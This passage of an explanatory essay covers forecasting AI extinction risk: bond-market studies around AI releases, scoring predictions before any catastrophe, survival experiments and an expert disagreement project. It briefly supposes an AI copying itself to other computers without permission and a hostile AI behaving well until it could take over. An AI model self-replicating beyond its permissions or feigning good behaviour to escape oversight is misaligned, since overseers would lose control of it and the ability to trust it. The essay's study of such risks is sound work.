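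The evidence so far doesn't fit the simple model well. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). Interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around those dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

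One reading is that each release made investors less afraid of extinction. In a simple version of the model, the average release would have lowered the yearly probability that investors assigned to an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The drop over all 30 releases would be 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start at 2.9% a year or more, or nearly 60% over 30 years. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, such as AI making rich people richer and so increasing the demand for safe savings.

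They also tested whether fear of extinction alone could explain the changes in bond prices. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out in the same year. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should alter both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds around the releases, so something else must have affected prices too.

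Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" that many estimates of the long-run real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the days around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They call the overall rise a puzzle and warn that the period is short and the estimates imprecise.

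Markets might also fail to correct a mistake about extinction. A trader who foresees a company's failure can profit when it happens, but one who knows that everyone will die can profit only beforehand, by spending borrowed money or by betting that other investors will become frightened in time. The second strategy is a bet on what other people will believe, as in reciprocal scoring, and it fails if they don't become frightened before they die.

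### Predictions that people can check

The remaining option is to predict things that would happen before a catastrophe, while people are still around to score the forecasts with ordinary methods. Forecasters could predict when a factory will first run for a year without human workers, how long robots will last between repairs, or whether an AI will copy itself to other computers without permission.

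Some claims about the aftermath can also be tested by experiment. An operator could lock the staff out of a data centre for a month and record what failed. Volunteers with seeds, hand tools and an offline language model could try to feed themselves for several years. The results would improve estimates of how long machines would run unattended and how well survivors would cope, although volunteers, unlike survivors, could give up and go home.

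Two forecasters could make all the same predictions about robots, factories and the chance of an AI takeover, yet put the chance of extinction given a takeover at 5% and 95%. Events before the takeover might not give either of them a better score. Good behaviour by the AI wouldn't settle who was right either, since a hostile AI might behave well until it could take over.

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very doubtful about the risk from AI, to look for early events that would settle the disagreement. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the doubtful group put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found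 would be expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.
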